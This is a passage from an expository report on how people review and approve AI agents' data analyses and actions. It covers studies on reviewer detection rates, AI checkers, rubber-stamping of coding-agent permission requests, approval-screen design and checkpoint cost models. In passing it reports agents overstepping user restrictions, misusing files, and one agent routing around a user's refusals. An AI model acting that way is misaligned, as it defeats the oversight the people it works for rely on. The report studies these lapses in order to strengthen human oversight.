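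A company that chooses signers by seniority should therefore not expect them to catch a larger share of errors, though familiarity with the dataset may still help.

### What changes when an agent did the work

An agent can produce analyses faster than people can read them. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) notes that students in Panko's experiment needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with about 20 unique formulas. The agent analyses that Balaji and colleagues examined contained about 18 decisions each. At the students' pace, one analysis would take about 40 minutes and ten would fill a working day, even if judging an exclusion took no longer than judging a formula. A reviewer with ten to approve in a morning will speed up, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) reports that people detect fewer errors when they inspect faster, and recommends stopping after about two hours.

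Another difference is that a person who does not understand a method often describes it awkwardly, which warns the reader, while a language model describes a poor choice as fluently as a good one. Schroter's reviewers looked for errors in well-written reports that had already passed peer review, whereas Panko's students had no prose to reassure them. The reviewers' detection rate of 29% to 33% may therefore be the better guide to AI-made work.

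In the formal inspection method that Panko recommends, the author usually begins by explaining the work's requirements and how it fits together. An agent can also answer questions, at any time, but it can draw only on the data file and its instructions, so the reviewer at a checkpoint is often the one who knows how the data arose. This is the main reason to hope that signers will do better than journal reviewers, who usually know less about a study than its authors.

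### ChatGPT on a team that looks for errors

The largest experiment on AI help with this kind of checking used real errors in published research. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, most with three members. Each team received a published social-science article with its data and code, and had seven hours to check whether the code reproduced the published numbers, look for coding errors, and propose further tests of the result.

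Some of the articles contained errors that the organisers had found earlier and not disclosed. These included badly merged datasets, wrongly restricted samples, and standard errors or control variables that did not match the article. Such mistakes are much closer to the analytic decisions an agent makes than errors in spreadsheet formulas are.

One group of teams worked without AI, and a second could use ChatGPT as they liked. In the third, the researchers passed the files to ChatGPT and followed its guidance. They were not supposed to read the article, the code or the data themselves.

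| Average per team | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the published result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Minutes until the result was reproduced | 82 | 93 | 180 |

A major error is one that could affect the claim being tested. Teams without AI found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006 after adjusting for the teams' make-up and the event). AI-assisted teams found more minor errors on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance. They were as good as teams without AI at reproducing results and proposing tests, so the harm was limited to finding errors, the task that most resembles sign-off.

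The result for known errors is less clear. The average team missed about 85% of them. The regression estimates imply that teams without AI missed roughly 78%, AI-assisted teams 82% and AI-led teams 93%, but the four-point difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. The gap in major errors may therefore come mainly from problems the organisers had not listed, or from a few teams that found many. Teams that used the statistics program Stata and had no AI did especially well.

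Whichever measure is right, three researchers with the code, the data and seven hours missed about four-fifths of the errors that the organisers knew about. They also had other tasks, and their reward, co-authorship of the paper, did not depend on how many errors they found. But someone who signs off an agent's work will rarely have that much time or two colleagues to help.

The events ran from February to November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the AI-led figures are certainly out of date. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on 221 tasks, and both reproduced a large share of the results. But reproducing a result is a much weaker test than finding an error in it, because faulty code gives the same wrong number each time it runs.

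### What an AI checker finds

An AI system can read the finished analysis on its own and give the signer a list of suspected errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, tested how complete such lists are by planting 100 errors in ten open-access psychology papers. He drew up 62 categories of error, from faulty statistics to unsupported causal claims, and made some of the errors by deleting text. The models found nearly every error in his first set, so he replaced it with a harder one.

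The best system, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, found 30. Together the systems found 93 because, like Panko's students, they missed partly different errors. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, but adding a different model did. Pooling the systems' lists was cheap, since most of the general-purpose models cost less than 50 cents per paper.

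The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak removed from one paper the statements about preregistration and the assurance that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the authors tried several analyses and reported the one that worked. In 2007, Panko predicted that spreadsheet checkers would have this weakness, because if a developer forgets the row for one of ten costs, nothing in the remaining cells looks wrong. Virk and Liu's business users also had trouble noticing omissions, so the person signing off may not catch the ones an AI checker misses.

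These scores are somewhat uncertain. A language model decided whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak spot-checked its decisions and the errors without reading all ten papers closely. He also notes that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers. If most errors in real analyses are omissions, 71 is too high.

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviews of projects that analysed time-series data, meaning measurements repeated over time. The comparison's strength is that the mistakes were real. The 72 projects came from a graduate course at the University of Michigan, where groups of students had modelled a process that nobody observes directly, such as the spread of an infection, from imperfect data such as reported cases. About five other students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked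 and combined their points. Four versions of Claude Code, with different instructions, then reviewed the same projects.

On average, each version raised only 32% to 36% of the problems in the human reviews, and the humans had not raised most of its points. The AI reviewers were best at finding code that ran without errors but calculated the wrong thing. They noticed data loaded in reverse order, observations that had silently disappeared, and numbers in the text that differed from those in the code. In one epidemic model, the formula for people losing their immunity used the number currently infected instead of the number recovered. All four versions found this error, which the human reviewers had missed.

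All four versions missed the same 271 human points. The largest groups concerned the line of argument (79) and the interpretation of results (77). Another 40 suggested a specific change to the model that would fix a problem, and 15 depended on knowledge of the subject, such as whether a dataset had a reasonable definition of a "free and fair" election. The remaining 60 were about figures, tables and presentation.

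This division of labour is encouraging for sign-off. In the reaction-time study, the checker could count the exclusions in each group, and the experimenter could judge the reason for them.

The instructions affected what the AI reviewers looked for. One version had a checklist that included comparing the model with a simpler one, and it noted the missing comparison in about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester. The version without a checklist never did. A checker can therefore find an omission if someone has written down beforehand what the analysis should contain. The checklist also had a drawback. In another project, the code never rebuilt an updated model, so the students had almost certainly compared the old model with itself, and only the version without a checklist noticed.

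AI agents matched the AI points to the human ones. Lee and colleagues checked a sample of the matches and judged 75% clearly right and 7.4% wrong. They verified only selected AI findings, so the many points that humans had not raised are a mixture of discoveries and mistakes.

### How many of the suspects are innocent

Litvak did not measure false alarms, but GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors, and 704 comments with reasoning switched off. Some of the other comments may concern real weaknesses already in the papers, but a signer would still have to check about 51 comments per paper. At three minutes each, that would take about two and a half hours, which is longer than the journal reviewers in the training trial spent on the whole manuscript.

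Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured both detection and false alarms in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and had AI reviewers read both the altered and the original versions. The best system found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the problems they reported in the original papers were clearly false.

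This is the share of objections that are wrong, so it is not directly comparable with the false alarms in earlier experiments. It leaves out vague or low-confidence objections, which also take up a signer's time. The rate depended heavily on the subject. Among the leading systems, 3% of the objections about general matters, such as contradictions within the paper, were false, compared with 30% of the objections about mathematics in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A signer who is weak in mathematics would be least able to dismiss the false mathematical objections. Other AI systems and automatic checks decided which objections were false, and a person checked the scoring of detected errors for only one paper.

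In the same experiment, Claude Code found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when its prompt was a single sentence asking for a referee report, and 61% when it had detailed instructions. Even with those instructions, it never downloaded a cited paper to check a citation, although it could have. Zubeldia and colleagues' own system had to retrieve the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for Claude Code. This is another reason to build important checks into the program.

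Experts rate AI reviewers' criticisms fairly well when the list is short. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper. The scientists judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewers, and they tended to exaggerate minor problems.

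Kim and colleagues also found that AI reviewers repeat one another. Two AI reviewers made the same point in 21% of comparisons, while two human reviewers did so in 3%. This and Litvak's finding that different models catch different errors can both be true, because he counted hard errors over long lists, while Kim's reviewers gave only five criticisms per paper, which limits each model to the points it ranks highest. In both cases, a checker based on the same model as the agent is a poor choice, since it may well share the misreading that caused the error.

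### Whether the signer keeps looking

A checker's list can help a reviewer find errors they would have missed, but it can also lead them to stop looking once they reach the end of it. Suppose (with invented figures) that an analysis contains ten wrong decisions, and a reviewer working alone would find five. A checker lists seven of the ten, mixed with false alarms. A reviewer who confirms all seven and then searches for the other three with their usual success would find between eight and nine on average. A reviewer who stops at the end of the list would find at most seven. If the false alarms also led that reviewer to dismiss two of the real errors, they would find five, the same as without the checker. The first estimate is optimistic, because the errors a checker misses may be hard for people to find too.

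One early experiment had a worse result than any of these. Panko reports that in 2005 Galletta and colleagues had students write with or without a grammar checker. The students who used it made more grammatical errors and often accepted wrong suggestions. Something similar could happen at a checkpoint that lets people edit. When one of the Claude Code versions found the immunity error in the epidemic model, it also recommended a wrong change to a neighbouring line. A signer who accepted the whole comment would have replaced one bug with another.

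The experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is the closer test, since it involved experts, real analyses and a comparison group without AI. AI-assisted teams found fewer major errors than teams without AI, which fits the worry that help makes people look less hard. Brodeur and colleagues mention that some responsibility may have shifted to the AI. But among the AI-assisted teams, those that used ChatGPT less tended to find fewer errors, the opposite of what one would expect if reliance were the cause, though this pattern could be chance. Writing prompts may have taken time that the teams could have used to read code. The teams also used ChatGPT as a general assistant and weren't given a finished list of suspected errors. So this evidence leans towards harm, but it doesn't settle whether a checker like the one Litvak tested would do harm.

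The spreadsheet experiments suggest an order of work that would limit the damage. Panko's students inspected the spreadsheet alone before they saw anyone else's list, so a colleague's findings could not cut their search short, and the gain came from pooling the lists. A signer could likewise record their own objections to an agent's decisions before seeing the checker's. This takes longer, and neither Galletta's students nor Brodeur's teams tried it. But it keeps the two searches separate, and a company could use the signers' records to see whether they were finding anything the checker had missed.

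## When approval becomes a formality

A company that kept such records would probably notice first that its signers approve almost everything. That could be because the agent makes good decisions or because the signers don't read them, and a list of approvals would look the same either way.

### Measuring rubber-stamping

Rubber-stamping is hard to observe directly because most checking happens in a person's head. The most useful evidence comes from comparing how often a person approves wrong proposals with how often the same person approves sound ones. If the two rates are equal, the approvals give no information about whether a proposal is sound.

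The overall approval rate is much less useful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, 30 of them wrong, and three people each review all of them.

| Reviewer | Sound proposals approved | Wrong proposals approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the 30 wrong ones | 970 of 970 | 0 of 30 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 at random | about 941 of 970 | about 29 of 30 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 970 of 970 | 30 of 30 | 100% |

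If 970 of an agent's 1,000 proposals are sound, a perfect reviewer approves 970, and so does someone who rejects 30 without reading any. An approval rate is therefore evidence against a reviewer only if there is a separate estimate of how many proposals are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 were wrong, a reviewer who approved 970 must have approved at least 70 wrong ones.

In the plan-approval experiment by He and colleagues, people trusted flawed plans about as often as sound ones, so their approvals were almost no evidence that a plan was sound. Some of them may still have studied every plan, since someone who checks hard without the necessary knowledge can score the same as someone who never looks. The difference hardly matters to whoever relies on the approval, but the remedies differ. A reviewer who lacks knowledge needs a better interface or a replacement, while one who never looks needs time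 or a reason to look. Some evidence of the checking itself would help distinguish the two cases.

### Signs in the approval log

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard way for banks and similar firms to describe their AI agents. Under this proposal, a firm can claim that people approve every important action only if the approval log supports the claim. The log should show reviewers taking time over approvals and sometimes editing or rejecting proposals. If it shows reflexive acceptance, the firm has to class the agent as one that handles the whole task and asks for help only when unsure, whatever its settings require. Hsu and colleagues offer these signs as suggestions rather than validated measures, and each sign can mislead.

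A very short time per decision shows that the reviewer didn't read the decisions, since nobody can read 18 of them in four seconds. Longer times prove little, because the screen may have been left open over lunch. A fairly short time can also be enough for a real review, since an experimenter who remembers the slow participants may need only a moment to judge their exclusion.

Edits show that the reviewer did something, but they may only change the wording of a chart label. Editing can also do harm, as in the experiment by He and colleagues, where it made sound plans worse. A log can also show whether the reviewer opened the evidence, such as the table of excluded rows. A reviewer who never opened it probably didn't check the decision, but one who did can still miss an error. In the study by Gu and colleagues, the software engineer P17 compared the explanation, the code and the data and still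 accepted a wrong answer.

Rejections can mislead in both directions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions. Experienced users increasingly let the agent proceed without step-by-step approval, but they interrupted it more often during complex tasks. A log that recorded only approvals would make these users look careless.

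Planting wrong proposals is the best of these checks because it measures detection directly. Hsu and colleagues suggest that firms occasionally insert a harmless but materially incorrect proposal, intercept it before it takes effect, and count how many reviewers catch it. The main difficulty is that each reviewer sees few planted errors. A reviewer who receives one a month and catches three of the first ten has an estimated detection rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A company can therefore learn about its reviewers as a group much sooner than about any one of them. The planted errors may also be easier to spot than the agent's own, and the company still has to count false alarms.

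Any of these signs will also become less useful once reviewers know their managers are watching it. If the company times reviews, people will leave the screen open longer. Planted errors are the hardest to game, since reviewers can catch them reliably only by checking.

### What users of coding agents do

Nearly all the field evidence comes from coding agents that ask for permission before actions such as deleting a file or running a command. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such requests in 15 of 21 commercial and open-source agent systems.

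Claude Code asked its users before running most commands until August 2026, when Anthropic began to change the default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic reads the higher figure as a sign that many people click through by reflex. That may be right, but careful people would also accept 97% of requests if 3% of the commands were bad.

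Many people have arranged not to be asked for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission requests. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a request, and 43% had a rule broad enough to cover any program in a language such as Python. With such a rule, an agent could carry out an entire data analysis in Python and rarely stop for approval.

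Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, one ordinary request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automatic check, in which a second model judges each command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

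These numbers are low for commands chosen to be clearly dangerous, but the testers worked in a test environment where a bad command could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused ordinary commands, so the comparison that defines rubber-stamping can't be made. It also published the results to support making the automatic check the default. In an earlier, more cautious account, it reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Anthropic calls switching to the automatic check "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

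Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Another question found that 33.6% had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate. About three-quarters look more closely when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. One interviewee with three hours to a deadline planned to read nothing and just test the result.

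Reviewers who approve most requests with little scrutiny may still check the risky ones carefully, which makes sense when most requests are trivial. But this works only if risky requests look risky. In data analysis, excluding data in a way that makes a treatment effect disappear can look the same as routine cleaning.

### Approvals that cover more than the reviewer saw

Even an attentive reviewer can give an empty approval if the screen shows too little information or the approval covers too much. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of these, 158 were cases of confirmed harm, and the rest were demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the request gave the user too little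 information to judge it. Some reports fall into both groups.

One of the thin requests was to run a Python file called setup.py. The name is routine, but approval authorised whatever code the file contained. A request that reads "Removed 12 outliers (6% of sample)" has the same problem, because the reviewer sees the name of the operation and has to guess its effect.

Because the reports are public complaints, they leave out every case where a person read a request and stopped the agent. They show that approval can fail in these two ways, but not how often it fails.

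A single approval can also allow too much when it covers future cases. Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Options, Not Clicks* that someone who selects "Always Allow" for a file search in one folder may also have allowed searches of the whole computer. They built a system that offers narrower choices, such as allowing searches only in the current folder, and asks again when the agent goes beyond them. In their study, the 16 participants gave these limited standing permissions 3.5 times as often as they gave unlimited ones with the ordinary buttons.

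The same distinction would help with analytic decisions. A standing approval to drop rows with missing values is reasonable for 3 rows but dangerous for 300. A narrower approval would let the agent drop such rows only if they make up less than 1% of each group, and would require a new approval otherwise, so the reviewer would know in advance how much data the agent could drop.

A refusal can be a formality too. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected his refusals. In the reaction-time study, a reviewer might reject the two-second cut-off, and the agent might then drop everyone more than three standard deviations from the mean, which could easily remove the same twelve people. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let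 users distinguish between refusing one action and refusing a whole approach. For an exclusion, refusing the whole approach would be something like "keep all 200 people, whatever the rule".

### Four screens and 960 decisions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the content of an approval screen matters. Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests from an agent working with email, documents or purchases. Half of the requests were legitimate and half broke a restriction the user had set.

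In their main example, a user asks the agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. Some steps later, the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request to what the agent did earlier. Similarly, a request to compare two group means in a data analysis looks harmless unless the reviewer knows which people an earlier step removed.

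Twenty people used each screen. The simplest screen briefly described the action, and the next added its exact details. Another also showed the user's original instruction and a chronological log of every step. The last, which Hossain and colleagues call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, held the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence. It showed the instruction word for word and included a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, with links to the steps that proved it, but it did not label the request a violation.

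| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Difference in approval rates | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 | 110 of 120 | 37 points | 16 s |
| Exact details added | 52 of 120 | 108 of 120 | 47 points | 23 s |
| Instruction and full log added | 39 of 120 | 105 of 120 | 55 points | 39 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 | 103 of 120 | 62 points | 33 s |

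By the measure introduced at the start of this section, a larger difference in approval rates means less rubber-stamping. The difference grew at every step, so none of the four groups was approving blindly, and their decisions clearly depended on what they saw. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Organising them by consequence seemed to help further, but this is uncertain. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was about 8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, with a 95% interval from 20 points lower to 4 points higher. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis and call it exploratory.

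People also did better with the ledger than with the log while taking less time, which is another reason to distrust time per decision as a sign of care. Both were much more tiring to use than the short description, with workload scores of 43 and 44 against 27 on a 100-point scale. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the ledger gave no advantage over the log, and people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each.

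Legitimate approvals fell only from 110 to 103 as the screens became richer, but the loss would be larger at work, where bad requests are rare. If 30 of 1,000 requests were unsafe and people kept the refusal rates from the experiment, moving from the barest screen to the ledger would stop about 9 more unsafe requests and block about 57 more legitimate ones. Only one refusal in seven would be correct. People would soon tire of this and refuse less, so the experiment's figures for unsafe approvals are probably too low for everyday work. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and suggest that future studies vary how common violations are.

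### Habituation and automation bias

Habituation is the fading of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers fits this description well, but it isn't quite proof. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to present the dangerous command, and the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

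But habituation within the session can't explain why more than four-fifths of the testers missed the command even early on. Some may already have been habituated by their own work with agents. Another likely cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes instead of using one's own judgement. Hsu and colleagues, summing up decades of research on automation, write that people who monitor a competent system become slow, disengaged and prone to approve by reflex. Reviewers therefore check a better agent less carefully, because each sound decision gives them a reason to check the next one less.

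Asking for approval less often should reduce habituation, but automation bias needs a different remedy, because a person who trusts the agent will still trust it when it asks only once a day.

One experiment shows that asking for approval less often can achieve little. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants approved or refused each action, some relied on an automatic check, and some wrote rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

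People who wrote rules received about 11 requests, compared with 18 for people who judged every action, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the agent was running. They usually approved the requests they then received, including those for 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

The reason they approved so readily is unclear. Perhaps choosing "ask" made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan compared whole designs that differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot isolate a cause. But it suggests that a person who has agreed in advance to be careful about, say, exclusions may still approve one when it comes up.

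Figures from the same experiment imply that people who judged each action blocked about 60% of the overreach, slightly more than the automatic check did. In Hossain's experiment, people with the simplest screen refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Both rates are far above the 13.6% for Anthropic's testers, who met one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. The tasks and the people differed too much for a strict comparison, but the results are consistent with the idea that people look harder when wrong proposals are common.

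### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make people think for themselves before they can rely on a machine's answer, for example by having them decide first or wait. In the best-known test, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three such designs with ordinary AI explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs reduced overreliance, meaning people accepted fewer wrong suggestions from the AI. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

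A checkpoint could use cognitive forcing by asking a question before showing the agent's proposal. In the reaction-time study, the question might be "Which participants, if any, should be left out, and why?" The experimenter might type "anyone who switched to another window". The agent's rule, to leave out everyone slower than two seconds, would then appear beside that answer, and the mismatch would be hard to overlook. If the experimenter saw the agent's rule first, they would only have to find it reasonable, which it is.

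Later experiments with related ideas have been less encouraging. Editing a plan did not sharpen people's judgement in the experiment by He and colleagues, and showing people arguments for both answers brought no overall gain in *Confirmation bias*. Neither experiment made people commit to an answer first, so they don't refute the 2021 result. But they suggest that extra effort helps only if people use it to produce something they can compare with the agent's proposal.

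Forced engagement can itself become a formality. After twenty such questions, a busy reviewer will type "none" and move on. Hsu and colleagues suggest tying forced engagement to specific hazards, which for an analysis might be an exclusion that removes more people from one group than from the other. A company would also have to accept that its reviewers will dislike the feature. If it judges a checkpoint by user satisfaction, it will probably remove the feature that makes the checkpoint work.

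### Do permission requests resemble analytic decisions?

This evidence is probably too gloomy for data analysis. A coding agent can ask for permission hundreds of times in a session, while Balaji and colleagues found only about 18 decisions in an analysis. Approving a command takes seconds and requires technical knowledge of what the command could damage, but a reviewer approving an exclusion can use what they know about the participants. Wrong decisions may also be more common in analyses, which would keep reviewers alert.

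The strongest evidence on this side is another figure from Anthropic. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the tool presents for approval, and the two groups are largely the same people. A plan concerns what users want from the work, and they evidently read it and have opinions about it. An analysis plan is much closer to these plans than to a permission request.

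But users may reject a plan that has no errors, because they have changed their minds or want it shorter. They may also be no better at spotting a flawed plan than the people He and colleagues tested.

Slower, more expert review also has a poor record. The *BMJ*'s reviewers found about a third of the major errors that Schroter and colleagues had planted. They were experts reading one manuscript, with no pop-ups to dismiss, so fatigue from repeated requests does not explain their low rate. Anyone who read the command that Anthropic's testers missed would have seen that it was dangerous. Few wrong analytic decisions are that obvious, so a reviewer who reads every word may still approve them.

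The habituation figures therefore have little bearing on a scientist who signs off one analysis a week, using data they collected themselves. That scientist is more likely to approve a mistake because it looks reasonable, or because the agent's explanation sounds right, than because of fatigue. The figures are more relevant to someone who approves ten analyses a day, because 18 decisions each adds up to 180 a day, the volume at which users of coding agents start clicking through. The findings about thin requests apply to both, since even a careful reviewer can't learn the split between groups from a sentence that leaves it out.

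No study has measured how approval rates or detection rates change over months of signing off analyses, so a company has to learn this from its own log and from errors it plants.

### Who answers for a signed analysis

A signature shows outsiders whom to hold responsible. Journals generally do not accept an AI system as an author because it cannot be held accountable for the work, so the human authors are responsible for every data exclusion in the paper, including the ones they never saw.

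That rule gives authors a reason to look, but it is a poor guide to fault within an organisation. Suppose a statistician signs "Removed 12 outliers (6% of sample)" and ten of the twelve turn out to have been in the treated group. If the screen had a button that showed the split, the statistician should have pressed it. If it had no such button, and the statistician had no access to the data, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the checkpoint. If the manager had assigned forty analyses that morning, no signer could have checked them all, and the manager must have known it. A signer can reasonably answer for what the screen showed and what an obvious question would have revealed. Holding the signer responsible for more than that shifts blame to the person with the least control over the system.

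Signers also need the right to refuse, and refusing must not burden them much. If an approval takes one click and a refusal means a meeting, an explanation and a missed deadline, even conscientious people will usually approve.

Existing rules may not settle these questions. According to Hsu and colleagues, the model risk guidance that American banking regulators issued in April 2026 leaves out generative AI and agents. Their proposal requires each agent's profile to name an accountable owner, who signs it. The owner answers for how the firm has set up the agent, including its tools, permissions and limits, but not for any particular analysis. An organisation that uses agents for analysis would need signatures from both the owner and the person who approves the analysis, because the approver can't answer for an agent that had access to the wrong database, and the owner can't answer for a cut-off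 in one study.

Two other parts of the proposal would work well for a single analysis. Each important entry in a profile records its source, which can be a measurement, the settings, a document or a named owner who vouched for it, and an entry with no evidence is marked as such. A sign-off could do the same for each decision. The experimenter might write "checked the twelve exclusions against the session notes" beside the exclusion rule and "accepted the agent's explanation, not checked" beside the standard errors. Readers would then know which parts of the analysis a person had examined, and signers could be honest about what they had not checked. Signers might also check more, since few people would want their name beside a page of "not checked".

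The profile also lists the changes that make it invalid, such as a new model or a new kind of task. A signed analysis needs a similar list. If the agent reruns the work after the sign-off with more data, a different exclusion rule or a new version of the model, the signature should lapse for every decision the change affects. Hossain and colleagues likewise require their approval screen to check again if the details of an action change after the review. Kazemitabaar and colleagues found that an agent's code sometimes did not appear to follow the assumption a person had edited, so the log should store the signature with the exact code and data version that the person approved. Otherwise nobody can establish later what the signer agreed to.

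## How many checkpoints to set, and where

An agent's analysis may contain about 18 decisions, and whoever builds the sign-off process has to choose which ones need a person's approval. Too few checkpoints let errors through, while too many tire reviewers until they approve by habit. Estimating the burden of a single checkpoint helps in comparing the options.

### The value of one checkpoint

At a checkpoint, the decision is either sound or wrong, and the reviewer either approves or refuses it. Refusing a wrong decision avoids a loss. Refusing a sound one wastes the time of whoever has to defend it or find an alternative. Approving changes nothing, because the agent would have gone ahead anyway. The reviewer spends time in every case. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the average value of the checkpoint:

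value = p × d × L − T − (1 − p) × f × F

Here p is the chance that the decision is wrong, and d is the detection rate. L is the loss avoided by catching an error, meaning the damage it would have done minus the work of fixing it now. T is the reviewer's time, f is the share of sound decisions the reviewer refuses, and F is the loss from each such refusal. L, T and F have to be in the same unit. The table uses minutes of work, and its figures are invented.

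| | Risky decision | Routine decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is wrong (p) | 7% | 1% |
| Detection rate (d) | 60% | 60% |
| Loss avoided by catching an error (L) | 600 min | 600 min |
| Reviewer's time (T) | 5 min | 5 min |
| Share of sound decisions refused (f) | 5% | 5% |
| Cost of refusing a sound decision (F) | 20 min | 20 min |
| Value of the checkpoint | +19 min | −2 min |

For the risky decision, the expected gain is 0.07 × 0.6 × 600, or about 25 minutes. Subtracting five minutes for the reviewer and one for false alarms leaves a net gain of 19 minutes. For the routine decision, the expected gain is under four minutes, which is less than the time the reviewer spends.

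With these figures, a checkpoint is worth setting if the decision has more than about a 1.7% chance of being wrong. If reviewers caught only 30% of errors, roughly the rate for the *BMJ*'s reviewers, the threshold would be 3.3%. If nobody reads the screen, d is zero, and the checkpoint takes a little time without catching any errors.

### Twelve decisions, four of them risky

The formula evaluates each checkpoint separately, but several checkpoints share one reviewer, so the detection rate depends on how many there are. Suppose an analysis has four risky decisions and eight routine ones, with the same chances of error as in the table, 7% for each risky decision and 1% for each routine one. The chance that all twelve are right is 0.93⁴ × 0.99⁸, or about 69%, so without any checks the chance of at least one error is about 31%.

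A checkpoint that catches half the errors cuts a 7% risk to 3.5% and a 1% risk to 0.5%. The middle column below shows the result of this multiplication for each arrangement, and the last column shows the sum of the individual checkpoints' values.

| Arrangement | Chance that at least one error remains | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| No checkpoints | 31% | 0 min |
| All twelve decisions, 50% detection | 17% | +36 min |
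| All twelve decisions, 20% detection | 26% | −28 min |
| Four risky decisions, 60% detection | 18% | +77 min |

Four checkpoints leave almost as few errors as twelve, because the four risky decisions account for 78% of the expected errors, and they take 20 minutes of the reviewer's time instead of an hour. Checking all twelve decisions leaves fewer errors only if the reviewer's detection rate stays above about 47%. The drop in that rate to 20% is an invented figure, but a fall is plausible, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had answered many requests.

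The answer also depends on the stakes. If an undetected error were ten times as harmful, all twelve checkpoints at 50% detection would be worth about 1,010 minutes, and the four would be worth about 980. Checking the routine decisions would then help slightly, but only if the reviewer stayed alert. At 20% detection, the twelve would be worth only about 360 minutes.

### When the assumptions fail

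The example assumes that someone knows which four decisions are risky. If one of the eight "routine" decisions actually had a 20% chance of being wrong, four checkpoints would leave a 33% chance of at least one error, and twelve checkpoints at 50% detection would leave 25%. Panko advises against inspecting only the spreadsheet formulas that look risky for a similar reason. One safeguard is to check one or two routine decisions at random in each analysis. This would catch few errors, but over many analyses it would show whether "routine" decisions really go wrong only 1% of the time.

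The example also assumes that errors occur independently, but a single misunderstanding of the question may lead an agent to define the outcome wrongly, choose the wrong covariates and fit the wrong model. If the four risky decisions always went wrong together, 7% of the time, the chance of any error without checks would be 14% instead of 31%. The formula would also overstate the value of the four checkpoints, because it would count the same mistake four times. An early checkpoint on what the question means could prevent most of the errors those four would catch, but a reviewer who shares the agent's misunderstanding would approve all four decisions.

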